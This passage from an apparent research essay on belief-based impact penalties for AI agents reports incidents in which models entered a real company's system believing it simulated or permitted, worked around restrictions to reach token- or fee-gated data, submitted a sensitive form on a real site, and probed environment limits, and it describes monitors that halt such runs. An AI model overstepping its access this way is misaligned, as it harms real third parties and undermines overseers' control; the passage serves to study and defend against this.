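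Anthropic now also uses monitors that halt a run when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. These monitors check the assumption behind the designers' predictions, so they don't need to forecast any harm. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company went further in October 2026 and cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting access makes the designers' model more accurate because it changes the environment to fit that model.

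### What carries over to formal penalties

The error about the environment applies most directly to language-model agents. Any penalty computed from an agent's beliefs, including Belief-AUP, shrinks toward zero as the agent becomes convinced that its surroundings aren't real. This one wrong belief reduces the predicted impact of every action, so designers would do better to set a minimum probability that the environment is real than to let the agent estimate it freely. With a minimum of 5%, the plan in the earlier calculation would have stayed at −0.5 whatever the agent argued. But the minimum would also make the agent too cautious in an actual simulation, where developers may want it to attack.

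How the models responded to evidence is less relevant to a formal penalty. Researchers replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. An agent that calculates a penalty while it plans can't ignore its forecast in this way, but a model could if the penalty was applied only during training.

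The incidents show that agents' estimates can be distorted when there is no penalty to escape, so they are not evidence that agents distort their beliefs to escape one. The pressure to finish the task may have been enough. When researchers offered the research model a way to end the task without penalty, the model used it in every replay, within four turns of losing its target.

Opus 4.7 said that its target was a real company in 89% of its answers to follow-up questions, and that it had permission to enter the system in 75%. More evidence that the company was real did not change its behavior, but a note from the operator forbidding access stopped it completely. An impact penalty on deleted accounts would apply whether or not the agent thought it had permission, so a mistaken belief about permission would matter less. But designers would need to exempt the changes they wanted.

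Some violations change very little and would escape an impact penalty even if the agent predicted their effects perfectly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and others in which it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal. A better forecast might have prevented the form submission, because someone receives the form and may act on it. But reading restricted data does not change it, so the agent needs a rule about access, whichever model predicts its impact.
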